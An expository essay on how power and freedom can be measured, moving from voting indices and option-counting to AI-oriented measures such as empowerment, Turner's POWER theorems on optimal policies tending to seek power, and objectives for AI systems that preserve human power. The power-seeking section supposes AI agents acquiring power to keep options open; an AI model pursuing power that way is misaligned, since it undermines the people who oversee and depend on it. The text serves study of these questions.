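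Even people who use the same index can disagree about whether a group has gained power. Garrett and Tsebelis asked why four Mediterranean governments would vote as a bloc in the Council, since their combined share of Banzhaf power would fall from about 0.32 to 0.25. Felsenthal and Machover answer that these shares measure power only relative to other countries. The bloc would be decisive with probability 0.355, whereas the four separate probabilities add up to 0.325. Even that sum overstates the chance that at least one of the four is decisive, because two governments can be decisive in the same vote. The bloc's share falls because forming it would also make other countries decisive more often.

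### How far an outcome responds

Napel and Widgrén answer Garrett and Tsebelis with a measure that can include preferences and procedures. They compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if the person had behaved differently or wanted something different. The person's power over a particular decision is the distance between the two outcomes. In a yes-or-no vote, this distance is 1 if the person is decisive and 0 otherwise. Averaging it as if everyone voted by coin toss gives the Banzhaf measure, and averaging with other weights gives the Shapley-Shubik index, apart from a change of scale.

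Suppose three people decide by majority what fraction of a budget to spend on schools, and their preferred fractions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. Majority voting leads to the middle one, 0.5. If the person in the middle preferred 0.51 instead, the outcome would also be 0.51, so her power is 1. If the person at 0.3 preferred 0.31 instead, the outcome wouldn't change, so his power is 0.

The measure also counts power that does not come from votes. In one of Napel and Widgrén's examples, someone without a vote proposes a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 unless four of five voters accept it. If everyone's preferred number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the proposer's average power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. An index based only on the voters' weights would leave the proposer out.

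This seems a considerable improvement on counting votes, and an observer who knows what people want can use that knowledge instead of assuming that all preferences are equally likely. But the shadow outcome is another reference point, and Napel and Widgrén leave open which one to use. In the school example, they could also ask how far each person could move the outcome by changing his or her preference as much as possible. If the person at 0.3 came to prefer 0.8, the outcome would rise from 0.5 to 0.8, which is as far as the person in the middle could move it. So the two have equal power when large changes are considered, although only the person in the middle has any power when the changes are small.

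### Power and luck

People can often get what they want without affecting the outcome. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. He thought a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome.

In the vote by coin tosses, C is decisive a quarter of the time and then always gets his way. In the other three quarters, his vote makes no difference, but half of that time he happens to want the result anyway. He therefore gets his way with probability 1/4 + 3/8 = 5/8, of which 3/8 is luck. If C instead always agrees with A, while B still tosses a coin, C gets his way every time, since he and A can together pass or block anything. But he is still decisive only a quarter of the time, when A votes yes and B votes no, so all of the increase is luck.

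In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues proposed an index that misses this difference, because it measures how close outcomes are, on average, to what a person wants. Napel and Widgrén object with a story about a group of boys whose leader proposes what to do each afternoon, while the others vote. The leader's little brother may come along but has no vote. Because he often wants the same things as his brother, he gets what he wants more often than the boys who vote, so the index assigns him more power than them.

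The distinction is harder to draw when some people benefit from how a whole society works. Dowding calls capitalists "systematically lucky" because politicians who want to win elections avoid harming business, so capitalists get what they want without having to act. Lukes and LaDawn Haglund object in *Power and luck* that capitalists constrain politicians just by going about their normal business. They also think calling this luck makes it seem apolitical, even though political choices gave capitalists more power in some countries than others.

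Part of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose a government keeps taxes low because it expects firms to invest less if taxes rise. If the government would raise taxes when firms were willing to invest anyway, its policy depends on what firms do, and a measure like Napel and Widgrén's could detect this without information about anyone's intentions. The observer must still decide whose behaviour to vary, because one firm's investment may make no difference even if all firms' investment together does. Dowding and Lukes could agree on the effect and still disagree about whether an unintended effect counts as power.

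### Why simple rules lead to counting

Counting can also measure what a person can do outside a vote. If B has ten options and A can close four of them, someone might say that A has a power of 4 over B. This count requires a reason to treat all the options alike, though it doesn't require a fair price or payoffs.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, derived such a rule from three conditions on how much freedom a set of options offers:

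1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only consistent ranking that meets these conditions ranks sets by their number of options. For example, {tea, coffee} and {milk, juice} must offer equal freedom. Tea alone and milk alone offer the same freedom, so adding coffee to both makes {tea, coffee} and {milk, coffee} equal. Coffee alone and juice alone also offer the same freedom, so adding milk to both makes {milk, coffee} and {milk, juice} equal. Similarly, {tea, coffee} offers more freedom than {tea}, so {tea, coffee, milk} offers more than {tea, milk}. Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that a larger set always offers more freedom than a smaller one, and that sets of the same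 size offer equal freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu call the result "naive". Suppose one person can travel only by train, and another only in a blue car. By the first condition, they are equally free. If both can also use a red car, they are still equally free by the third condition, although one can choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. If a government closed the railway and allowed a green car instead, the number of options would stay the same.

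Amartya Sen also rejected the first condition. He thinks it absurd to say that, when he wants to walk home from the office, he has as much effective freedom if he may only hop home on one leg as if he may only walk. This objection brings preferences back into the measurement. The survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes how Peter Jones and Robert Sugden tried to include preferences without relying on the wishes of the person in question. On their account, a new option is significant if some reasonable person would prefer it to everything already available.

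It seems natural that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding any other option leaves it unchanged. But Jones and Sugden showed that these two principles contradict the first of Pattanaik and Xu's conditions. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then:

- {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}, because walking is a significant addition.
- {hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}, because neither includes a choice.
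- {walk} offers the same freedom as {walk, hop}, because hopping adds nothing significant.

Together these would make {walk, hop} offer more freedom than itself. Someone who wants to weigh options by what reasonable people prefer has to give up one of the three principles. (*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a similar theorem to argue that freedom of choice has no value in itself.)

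Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, notes that deciding which preferences are reasonable is also controversial. Using a person's own preferences avoids that decision, but then people who get used to a restriction can count as no less free than before. Costella proposes asking instead how much an option contributes to people's ability to express themselves. She thinks we can infer this from little more than their own preferences.

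### Which options are the same

An observer can account for the similarity between the red and blue cars without asking what anyone prefers. In *Freedom of Opportunity*, Ryan (2012) describes a later rule by Pattanaik and Xu that divides the options into the fewest possible groups of similar options and counts the groups. The two cars then count as one option, and a train and a car count as two. But the rule doesn't determine which options are similar, so someone has to decide that first.

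Counting options may be easy for cars, since most people who only want to get to work would agree that the colour doesn't matter. Counting is harder for a village church that holds one Mass in Latin and another in the local language. An atheist may regard them as the same service at different times, while some Catholics would attend only one of them. If a bishop can cancel the Latin Mass, he can remove an option as those Catholics count them, but not as the atheist does.

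Someone could avoid judging how similar options are by describing them physically, for example by where and when people can move. The political philosopher Ian Carter is the best-known defender of measuring freedom without valuing the options. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* reports his claim that an empirical measure can account for the link between freedom and diverse options as well as an evaluative one can, but argues that his measure cannot do this properly.

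Charles Taylor's comparison of traffic lights with religious liberty is a good test of any measure that counts options equally. Traffic lights stop people many times a day, but hardly anyone considers them a serious loss of freedom. A ban on worship is a serious loss even for people who worship only once a week. Taylor concludes that we cannot compare freedoms without judging how significant the restricted activities are.

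A defender of counting might reply that a ban on worship closes far more options than it seems to, because it rules out every prayer, service and procession that people could have held. Whether this reply works depends on what is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that traffic lights delay each of a million people for five minutes a day, and that a ban stops 100,000 of them from spending an hour a week in worship. The lights take up 35 million minutes a week and the ban takes up 6 million, so by this count the lights restrict people more. But the ban restricts people far more if we count every minute in which they could have worshipped, whether or not they wanted to, because it closes that option to all million people at every hour of the day.

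Carter's side can fairly say that the extent of freedom is distinct from its value, and Ryan also lists the two as separate things to rank. A person who thinks worship is worthless can still admit that a ban on it leaves people able to do fewer things. But to say how many fewer, an observer has to decide whether a week of prayers is one option or seven, and whether a prayer at noon differs from the same prayer at one o'clock. Observers who all divide the day into minutes will get the same answer, but their rule counts an hour of prayer as much as an hour at a red light, and Taylor denies that the two are equal.

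## Measuring power by the goals an agent could reach

Computer scientists looking for a measure of power that a machine could calculate also had to decide how to count options. A program with a model of its surroundings can work out where its actions could lead, but it has no basis of its own for ranking an hour of prayer above an hour at a red light. The measures researchers have built this way mostly count results or goals rather than actions, so being able to ring a doorbell with a different finger doesn't increase an agent's measured power.

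### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. According to the introduction *Empowerment* (2013), it combines how much an agent influences its surroundings with how much of this influence the agent can perceive. The formula comes from engineering, where channel capacity is the amount of information that a line can carry. The agent's action plays the part of the message sent, and its later sensor reading plays the part of the message received. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a) and its sensors then register s, then

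empowerment = the maximum, over all choices of p(a), of I(a; s),

where I(a; s), the mutual information, is how many bits the reading s reveals about the action a. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities.

A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit of empowerment. If one time in ten the light does the opposite of what the user chose, empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, and if the light goes on and off at random, it falls to 0. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits. When nothing is random, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count of options, with the results the agent can bring about counted as the options.

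The maximum in the formula prevents duplicate actions from distorting the figure. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the last action half of the time. If we assumed instead that the agent takes all 100 actions equally often, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits. (The two figures are not in the paper.)

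An observer still has to decide which results count as different. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), empowerment depends on a time horizon and a "resolution convention", among other things. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a sensor selects the parts of the future the agent wants to control. A sensor that registers colour distinguishes a red car from a blue one, so choosing a sensor raises the same difficulty as dividing up options.

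Empowerment also doesn't depend on what people want to do with their influence. A prisoner with ten light switches in his cell can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of light, so his empowerment is 10 bits. A woman with a key to her front door and no switches can only leave or stay, so hers is 1 bit. The formula contains no goal, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out. For the same reason, Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, thinks we can't infer from a loss of empowerment what a person can still attain by their own standards.

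### An average over possible goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues brought goals into the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They wanted to know whether AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to seek power. Their measure, which they write as POWER to distinguish it from the ordinary word, is the average of the best results an agent could achieve for many different goals. A goal here is a reward function R, which assigns a payoff to each outcome. In a simplified form,

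POWER = the average, over a distribution of reward functions R, of the highest R the agent can attain.

For instance, suppose each outcome's payoff is independent of the others and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one outcome has a POWER of 1/2, an agent that can choose between two has 2/3, and an agent that can choose among three has 3/4. Turner and colleagues prove that states with "more options", in a sense they define precisely, tend to have more POWER, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy.

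These results depend on the distribution of goals. Suppose an agent can go left, where it gets outcome a, or right, where it can choose between b and c. With the distribution above, going right gives more POWER (2/3 against 1/2) and is better for two thirds of the reward functions. If we draw the payoff of a from between 1 and 2 and leave the others unchanged, going left gives a POWER of 3/2 and is always better. Turner remarks in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that what optimal policies "tend" to look like seems to depend on one's prior beliefs. According to Oberman, the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney object that the theorems about power-seeking get their generality from the assumed distribution.

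Turner partially answers this by showing that his results also apply when we know the agent's reward function. He considers the function together with all its relabellings. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 for outcome a and nothing for b or c, so that going left is better. If we swap the labels so that b or c gets the reward instead, going right is better. Going right is therefore better in two of the three relabellings. This method avoids assuming a distribution of rewards, but it counts every relabelling equally, just as the Banzhaf measure counts every combination of votes equally. Someone who thinks most agents want outcome a would not accept that equal weighting.

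When an observer measures a person's power, choosing the distribution over goals means choosing how much each goal matters. The observer could base it on what people say they want, but Lukes's examples of the widows and the contented wives show that such answers can be unreliable.

Oberman also objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck, because an agent that receives high payoffs whatever it does has a lot of POWER. In the example, when a's payoff lay between 1 and 2, going left gave the agent more than twice as much POWER as going right, although it had nothing to choose there and Barry would have called it lucky.

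### POWER with several players

What a person can achieve usually depends on what others do. In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project Turner mentored, Stavrianos (2021) uses the example of a team project, where your teammates might carry out all your instructions, sabotage everything you do, or pursue their own goals. Turner explains in the comments that he first thought of assuming the worst case, in which everyone works against you, but he and Stavrianos decided instead to hold the other players' strategies fixed. Your POWER is then the average, over your possible goals, of the most you could get by changing only your own actions.

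Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total. The two sums are equal only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

A simple coin game shows why. A and B each choose heads or tails. A wins a euro if the choices match, and B wins it if they differ. Suppose both always choose heads. A wins every time and could not do better, so A's POWER is 1. But B could win every time by switching to tails, so B's POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2 although there is only one euro. If both toss their coins instead, neither can improve on an average of half a euro by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum is 1. B's mistake counts twice in the first case because A profits from it and B could correct it.

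One commenter found the theorem obvious. Turner replied that he hadn't believed it at first, because he had expected the total to stay constant however well people played. Stavrianos adds that playing better leaves your own POWER unchanged and reduces your opponents'. If A starts tossing the coin while B still always chooses heads, B's POWER falls from 1 to 1/2, and A's stays at 1 only because B is still careless.

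Stavrianos concludes that one player's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. In the constant-sum case, this partly reflects the assumption that the players' interests are opposed. Someone who hires a cleaner for the gutters is in a different position, because both sides gain. Stavrianos suspects that if everyone has the same goals, everyone can have as much POWER as they would if the others simply obeyed them. So before applying the theorem to a factory or a marriage, an observer has to find out how far the people in it want the same things. (In a later note above Stavrianos's post, Turner warns that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as the goals of trained AI systems. This matters for predicting what such systems will do, but not for the arithmetic, in which a reward function is only a list of payoffs.)

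### What one agent could cost another

POWER is a kind of power-to, even with several players. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define a kind of power-over. They wanted to build teams of AI systems in which no single failure or betrayal would ruin everyone's work. An assembly line, for example, may produce more than people working separately, but each person on it can bring it to a halt. Their measure is

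j's power over i = i's expected payoff if everyone acts as they do now − i's expected payoff if j once takes the action that is worst for i.

After that one action, j goes back to behaving as before. In one of Li and Dennis's games, a player chooses between X, which gives a payoff of 3, or 0 if the other player attacks, and Y, which always gives 2. Choosing X gives the other player a power of 3, and choosing Y gives the other player none. If a player subtracts λ times this power from the payoff, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better when λ is above 1/3. λ represents how much a player cares about safety, but the power of 3 does not depend on it. Li and Dennis say they make no normative claims about how power should be defined or regulated.

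They also describe a game in which player 2 loses 8, 9 or 10 depending only on player 2's own choice. Player 1 has no power over player 2 in this game, because all of player 1's actions are equally bad for player 2.

This has an odd consequence in the slave society described earlier, where a day with a beating is worth 4 to a slave and a day without one is worth 10. Suppose a beating is the worst thing a master can do. A master who never beats his slave has a power of 10 − 4 = 6, while one who does so every day has a power of 4 − 4 = 0. The measure counts only harm that someone could still add, which makes sense for engineers who want to prevent failures but makes the crueller master look powerless.

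We can repair this by subtracting the slave's worst payoff from the best that the master could give him, which is 10 − 4 = 6 for both masters. This figure requires no view about how masters ought to behave. Unlike a comparison with the normal payoff, it also does not shrink when every master is cruel. (Neither the slave example nor the repair is in Li and Dennis's paper.)

But an observer needs a list of the actions available to j. If the list includes everything physically possible, nearly everybody has enormous power over everybody nearby, since a stranger on a train could stab the passenger beside him. Excluding illegal actions would make the measure depend on the law, which allowed the beatings. Excluding improbable actions would bring back a comparison with what usually happens. A more neutral solution is to report a second figure for how much the person would lose by acting. The stranger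 would probably go to prison, whereas the master would lose nothing.

### An ordering without goals or weights

Oberman describes a comparison that uses neither a distribution of goals nor payoffs. One situation, x, gives a person at least as much power as another, y, if every future that the person could bring about from y is also one they could bring about from x. If F(x) is the set of futures attainable from x, including those that a person gets by choosing at random, then

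x gives at least as much power as y if F(x) contains all of F(y).

Lukes accepted a simple version of this when he allowed that someone who can do everything another person can, and more, has more power. Oberman adds that F(x) contains everything in F(y) exactly when, whatever payoffs anyone assigns, the best result attainable from x is at least as good as the best attainable from y. The first condition clearly implies the second. Conversely, if F(y) contains a future that is missing from F(x), somebody could value that future enough that y would be better for them.

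Suppose a person in situation x can choose any probability of getting a job between 0 and 0.9. In situation y, she can choose only between 0.1 and 0.5. She can choose every probability in x that she can in y, and more, so x gives her more power. In situation z, she can choose any probability between 0.5 and 1. The ordering does not rank x and z. Someone who wants the job would prefer z, where she can be certain to get it, and someone who wants to avoid it would prefer x.

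A socialist and a libertarian who agree on the facts will agree on these rankings. Oberman points out that a measure that never falls when someone's attainable futures increase also never contradicts the ordering, so such measures can disagree only about pairs that the ordering leaves unranked. One of his examples is a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor person who can go anywhere, who are unranked because each can do things the other can't.

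There are many such pairs. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and each has an even chance of being attainable from any given situation. The ordering then ranks only about 11% of pairs of situations. With twenty outcomes, it ranks about 0.6%. (These percentages are not Oberman's.) Real situations are not random collections of outcomes, and taking something away from a person without giving anything in return usually produces a ranked pair. But the calculation suggests that the ordering can rarely compare two people who lead different kinds of lives.

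It also matters how one describes a future. Oberman describes it by how much time a person spends in each state and what they do there, with later time counting for less. If we take this literally, no two different starting states are ranked. Suppose that being in state y pays 1, but that any step which may lead to y costs the expected value of the visit, discounted for the delay. Later visits to y then cancel out, so a person who starts in y ends up with 1 and a person who starts in x ends up with 0. These payoffs favour y, and exchanging the two states gives payoffs that favour x. (This argument is not in Oberman's paper, which mostly compares the same state under different degrees of influence by an adviser.)

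To compare the housebound person with anybody else, an observer therefore has to describe futures more coarsely, for instance by where people live and work in ten years. This is also a choice about how to divide up options, but it causes fewer problems here than it did for counting. If x ranks above y under a fine description, x cannot rank below y under a coarser one, because x's set still contains every future in y's after futures are merged. If a bishop reduces a Catholic's power by cancelling the Latin Mass, an atheist who describes futures more coarsely may see no change in her power, but he cannot see an increase.

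### From one goal to a number of bits

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) want a measure of human power that gives a number for every situation. They propose that AI systems should choose actions that maintain and increase human power, which the systems can't do with an ordering that leaves most pairs unranked. The measure uses the goals people might have rather than their actual goals, because actual goals change and are hard to identify.

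They begin with a single goal, which they define as a set of states in which a person would have what she wanted. Her ability to attain goal g, written C(g), is 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise

C(g) = γ × the expected value of C(g) one step later,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes delayed success count for less. If γ is 0.9, a goal that she is certain to attain in two steps has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A goal that she has an even chance of attaining in the next step, and no chance of attaining later, has C = 0.45. The probabilities describe what the person would probably do if she had the goal, including her mistakes.

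Heitzig and Potham justify this formula with axioms, conditions that they think such a measure should meet. For example, C should depend only on the probabilities of what happens, and it should be 0 exactly when there is no chance of attaining the goal. It should also rise when the person's prospects at the next step improve. Several formulas meet these conditions, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that they chose the simplest.

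The next step combines all her possible goals into her individual power, measured in bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, with the sum running over all possible goals.

The setting ζ has to be greater than 1. The table shows where the parts of the formula come from.

| Condition on individual power | What follows from it |
|---|---|
| It depends only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are; each goal contributes independently; unattainable goals add nothing | A sum in which all goals count alike |
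| Making an already likely goal more attainable, at the equal expense of a less likely one, increases power | Reliable success counts for more than its probability |
| Delaying all goals equally never changes which situation gives more power | C(g) enters as C(g)^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two unrelated matters adds up | The logarithm |

Heitzig and Potham called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). The last condition in the table now gives a reason for that choice.

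Ignoring delays, a person who can choose with certainty between two goals has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides between them whatever she does, and ζ is 2, she has log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because no control over two equally likely results then scores as far below zero as full control scores above it.

They call the first part of the first condition "Neutrality". It means that the formula treats goals alike, just as an anonymous measure treats people alike, so it has the same effect as counting options equally. Suppose a boxer is so good that he can decide whether to win or lose a fight. With the goals {win, lose}, he has 1 bit. An observer who distinguishes winning on points from winning by a knockout, both of which the boxer can also choose, lists three goals and finds that he has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The boxer can do exactly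 what he could do before. (The example is not in the paper.)

Heitzig and Potham recognise this danger. They write that the list of goals could distort the measure, whether by mistake or through manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others. As an alternative, they suggest dropping the separate list and treating every state in the model as a possible goal. If ζ is 2, the individual power then satisfies

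2^I(now) = 1 + γ² × Σ p² × 2^I(next),

where the sum runs over the possible next states, and p is the probability that the person gets to each of them if she tries.

But this formula can assign power to someone who has no choices. Suppose a woman will pass through a very long series of states whatever she does. She attains each state with certainty, so with γ = 0.9 the sum is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, which gives her 2.4 bits. If the model divides each step into two shorter ones and keeps the discount over the same period unchanged, the figure rises to 3.3 bits. (These calculations are not in the paper either.) Without a list of goals, the measure depends on how finely the model divides time, and it also counts a long future as power.

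The measure can also fall when people get more options, because Heitzig and Potham assume that people make mistakes. Suppose a customer is ten times as likely to pick the dish she wants as any other single dish on the menu. With 9 dishes, she picks it with probability 10/18, and with ζ = 2 her power is about 1.5 bits. With 100 dishes, the probability falls to 10/109 and her power to about −0.2 bits. Heitzig and Potham show that the best menu size in such a case is about 9. A system that maximised empowerment would offer as many dishes as it could.

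This seems sensible as advice to a restaurant. However, everything on the short menu is also on the long one, so the neutral ordering ranks the long menu at least as high. The two disagree because the ordering ranks menus by what the customer could do if she chose well, while Heitzig and Potham's measure reflects what she would probably manage. How often diners pick the wrong dish is a question of fact, but whether their mistakes reduce their power depends partly on what "power" should mean.

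### Adding up different people's power

An AI system that deals with many people will often have to choose between increasing one person's power and increasing another's. Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's individual power into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), with the sum running over all people.

The setting ξ, which must be positive, determines how much the measure favours people with little power. The conditions behind this formula include anonymity. They also require that moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total, as long as it does not reverse their order, and that adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged.

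Consider two people with 2 bits each, and another two with 1 bit and 4 bits. The table shows the aggregate power of each pair under two settings. (Heitzig and Potham do not discuss this example.)

| Individual power | P when ξ = 1 | P when ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits and 2 bits | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 1 bit and 4 bits | 0.83 | −0.76 |

The equal pair has more aggregate power when ξ is 1, but the unequal pair has more when ξ is 0.1. The ranking changes at ξ ≈ 0.69. In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham asked for a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's last bit of power, so only the 2026 version allows 0.1.

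They also prove how strong this protection is. If ξ is 1 and one person falls from 1 bit to 0, raising one other person from 1 bit to any amount cannot make up for it, but raising two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each could. If ξ is 2, raising three others by any amount would not be enough. Heitzig and Potham admit that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

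A further formula combines aggregate power over time and across uncertain futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ δᵗ × 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ],

where Pₜ is the aggregate power after t steps, δ is a second discount for delay, and E is the average over possible futures. Heitzig and Potham describe all six settings in these formulas as normative.

| Setting | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| γ | Goals that take longer to attain count for more |
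| ζ | Goals that people can attain reliably count for more |
| ξ | The least powerful people get more protection |
| δ | Power in the distant future counts for more |
| η | Power that stays even over time counts for more |
| ρ | Reducing uncertainty counts for more |

The axioms did not always determine even the form of the equation. They allowed three forms for combining power over time, one of which would favour uneven power. Heitzig and Potham chose the form that gives an AI system a reason to even out power over time, because they wanted it to do that.

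### Declared and hidden settings

People who disagree about ξ can rank the same two pairs in opposite ways, so aggregate power is not value-neutral. Adding up the bits instead amounts to choosing a setting with no protection for the less powerful, because it ranks pairs exactly as Heitzig and Potham's formula does as ξ approaches 0. Everyone who adds up the bits gets 4 for the equal pair and 5 for the unequal pair, but only because they have all made that choice.

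There are at least two ways to add up people's power that look like plain counting, but they treat inequality differently. A person with 1 bit can choose between 2 goals, a person with 2 bits between 4, and a person with 3 bits between 8. If we add up bits, two people with 2 bits each have the same total as a pair with 1 and 3, but if we add up goals, the equal pair has 8 and the unequal pair has 10.

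When the setting is explicit, people can check which results depend on it. Two people with 3 bits each rank above a pair with 1 and 4 bits for every positive value of ξ, so observers can agree on this ranking whether they care a great deal or very little about the less powerful. They will also agree that the ranking of a pair with 2 bits each against the pair with 1 and 4 depends on whether ξ is above 0.69. An observer who adds up the goals each person could reach would reject even the first ranking, since 8 + 8 is less than 2 + 16. To agree with the others, that observer would have to accept that moving bits from the more powerful to the less powerful is an improvement.

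That condition is itself a value judgement, but it isn't one of the six settings, and neither are the list of goals and the decision to count all goals equally. A reader who varied all six settings and found that the boxer was always more powerful than his neighbour could easily think this result was neutral, when it might depend entirely on someone having listed two ways of winning. Heitzig and Potham do say that independent critics should examine the choice of goals, among other things.

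The condition about all-powerful people may be the most controversial. Suppose two people have 2 bits each, and a third person arrives who can attain any goal but leaves the other two as they were. Aggregate power does not change, whatever the value of ξ. This will seem reasonable to someone who worries only about how much people can do for themselves, but someone who worries about domination will want to know what the newcomer could do to the other two, which the formula omits. Heitzig and Potham leave people's ability to affect one another's power for later research. An observer could get part of the answer by calculating how many bits each of the two would lose if the newcomer turned against them.

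## When an AI system stands between the parties

Suppose a buyer and a seller trade through an AI system that finds offers, checks the goods and draws up the contract. With its help they gain 1 in total. Without it they could still trade directly and gain a, a number between 0 and 1. Nobody gains anything unless both the buyer and the seller take part. (The case is invented, and it treats the system, or the company that collects its fees, as a third player.)

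Under the Shapley value, the intermediary adds something only if it joins last, which happens in a third of the possible orders. It then adds 1 − a, so its payoff is (1 − a)/3. The buyer and the seller split the rest equally and get 1/3 + a/6 each.

When the system is new, direct trade works nearly as well, and a is 0.8. Over the years the buyer forgets how to judge goods, the seller loses touch with customers, the old marketplace closes, and a falls to 0.

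| | a = 0.8 | a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of each person | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Payoff of the intermediary | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Each person's loss if the intermediary withdraws | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| The intermediary's loss if one person withdraws | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Power is balanced at both dates by the withdrawal definition, as the theorem on balanced contributions requires. The losses from withdrawal are five times as large at the later date, so the people and the intermediary depend on each other more, but still equally. Between the two dates, the intermediary's payoff rises by 0.27, while the buyer's and the seller's each fall by 0.13. An observer can find this change only by comparing the later payoffs with the earlier ones. If the first date counts as normal, the intermediary has power over both people by Wiese's definition.

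The size of the loss depends on the date chosen for comparison, though. Before the system existed, the buyer and the seller got 0.4 each. Each has lost only 0.07 since then, half as much as since the system's early days. An operator who wanted to report no loss could compare with last year, when a was already 0. Observers who agree on a date will calculate the same loss whatever they think of the operator, but they can't work out from the payoffs which date to choose.

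### Skills that fade with use

Oberman describes a driver who starts asking an AI assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so she stops checking. A year later she follows its directions turn by turn and could not work out the route on her own.

Suppose she used to arrive on time on 90% of her trips without help, would now manage only 50% without help, and manages 95% with the assistant. The assistant adds 5 percentage points compared with her old skill and 45 compared with her present skill. The first figure is what she has gained since she began to use it, and the second is what she would lose if it stopped working. A company that advertises the second figure as a benefit would be taking credit for making up a loss of skill that its own product caused.

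Neither figure exactly measures the assistant's effect, because her skill might have changed anyway as she grew older or the roads changed. To measure that effect, an observer needs to know how well she would drive today if she had never used the assistant. The observer could estimate this from drivers of a similar age who don't use assistants, but not once everybody uses one.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude in *Who's in Charge?*, judge such cases differently. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, to use their example, is not disempowered. The driver would probably not count as disempowered by this standard either, although she depends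 on the assistant far more than before.

### What a person can secure against an adviser

Oberman's own measures are for an AI adviser that can only talk. The adviser affects the world only when a person follows its advice, which she does with a probability that Oberman writes as ε. This probability changes as the conversation continues:

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message increases her reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If ε is 0.3, η is 0.1 and δ is 0, the next ε is 0.37.

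Oberman sets four conditions for measuring power in this setting:

1. The measure does not assume a probability distribution over goals, since the person has her own preferences.
2. It tracks the ability to make outcomes different, and not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. It is zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and if the person always obeys, it equals the power of an agent that acts directly.
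4. Subtraction yields a single number for how much the person has lost.

Oberman thinks the person's power and the adviser's power need different formulas. The person's should measure what she can still secure, while the adviser's should measure how far the adviser could move events away from the course she would have chosen, so an ability to destroy things counts as power. A single formula would either credit the adviser with the person's resourcefulness or overlook a message that changes nothing now but closes off her options later.

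This gives up anonymity, since the person and the adviser are measured by different formulas. Few people will mind when the adviser is a chatbot, but if a human doctor advises a patient, someone may reasonably ask why the patient is measured by what they can secure and the doctor only by what they could disrupt.

For the person, the measure is the best result she can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

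W(u, ε) = the maximum over her plans of the minimum over the adviser's messages of her expected payoff,

where u stands for a set of preferences. Her power is the whole list of these guarantees, with one entry for every u. The adviser's power is the largest shift it could produce in what she does and what happens to her, compared with what she would do by default.

In Oberman's simplest example, a person chooses every day between a hard task worth 1 to her and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, she always does the hard task. If ε is 0.3 and the adviser always recommends the easy task, she does the hard one on 70% of days. Her guarantee is 0.7 a day, and the adviser's power is 0.3. If ε rises to 0.37, her guarantee falls to 0.63.

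If the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done alone, a higher ε never raises the person's guarantee, whatever her preferences, and never lowers the adviser's power. Since this holds for every set of preferences, it also holds for every measure that respects the neutral partial ordering, and observers do not need to agree on which goals matter.

The result also depends on the assumption that when she does not follow the advice, she acts without using what the adviser told her. In practice, a driver who is unexpectedly told to turn left may guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road. Oberman's model leaves this response out, so the result does not show that listening more reduces the power of somebody who uses advice as information.

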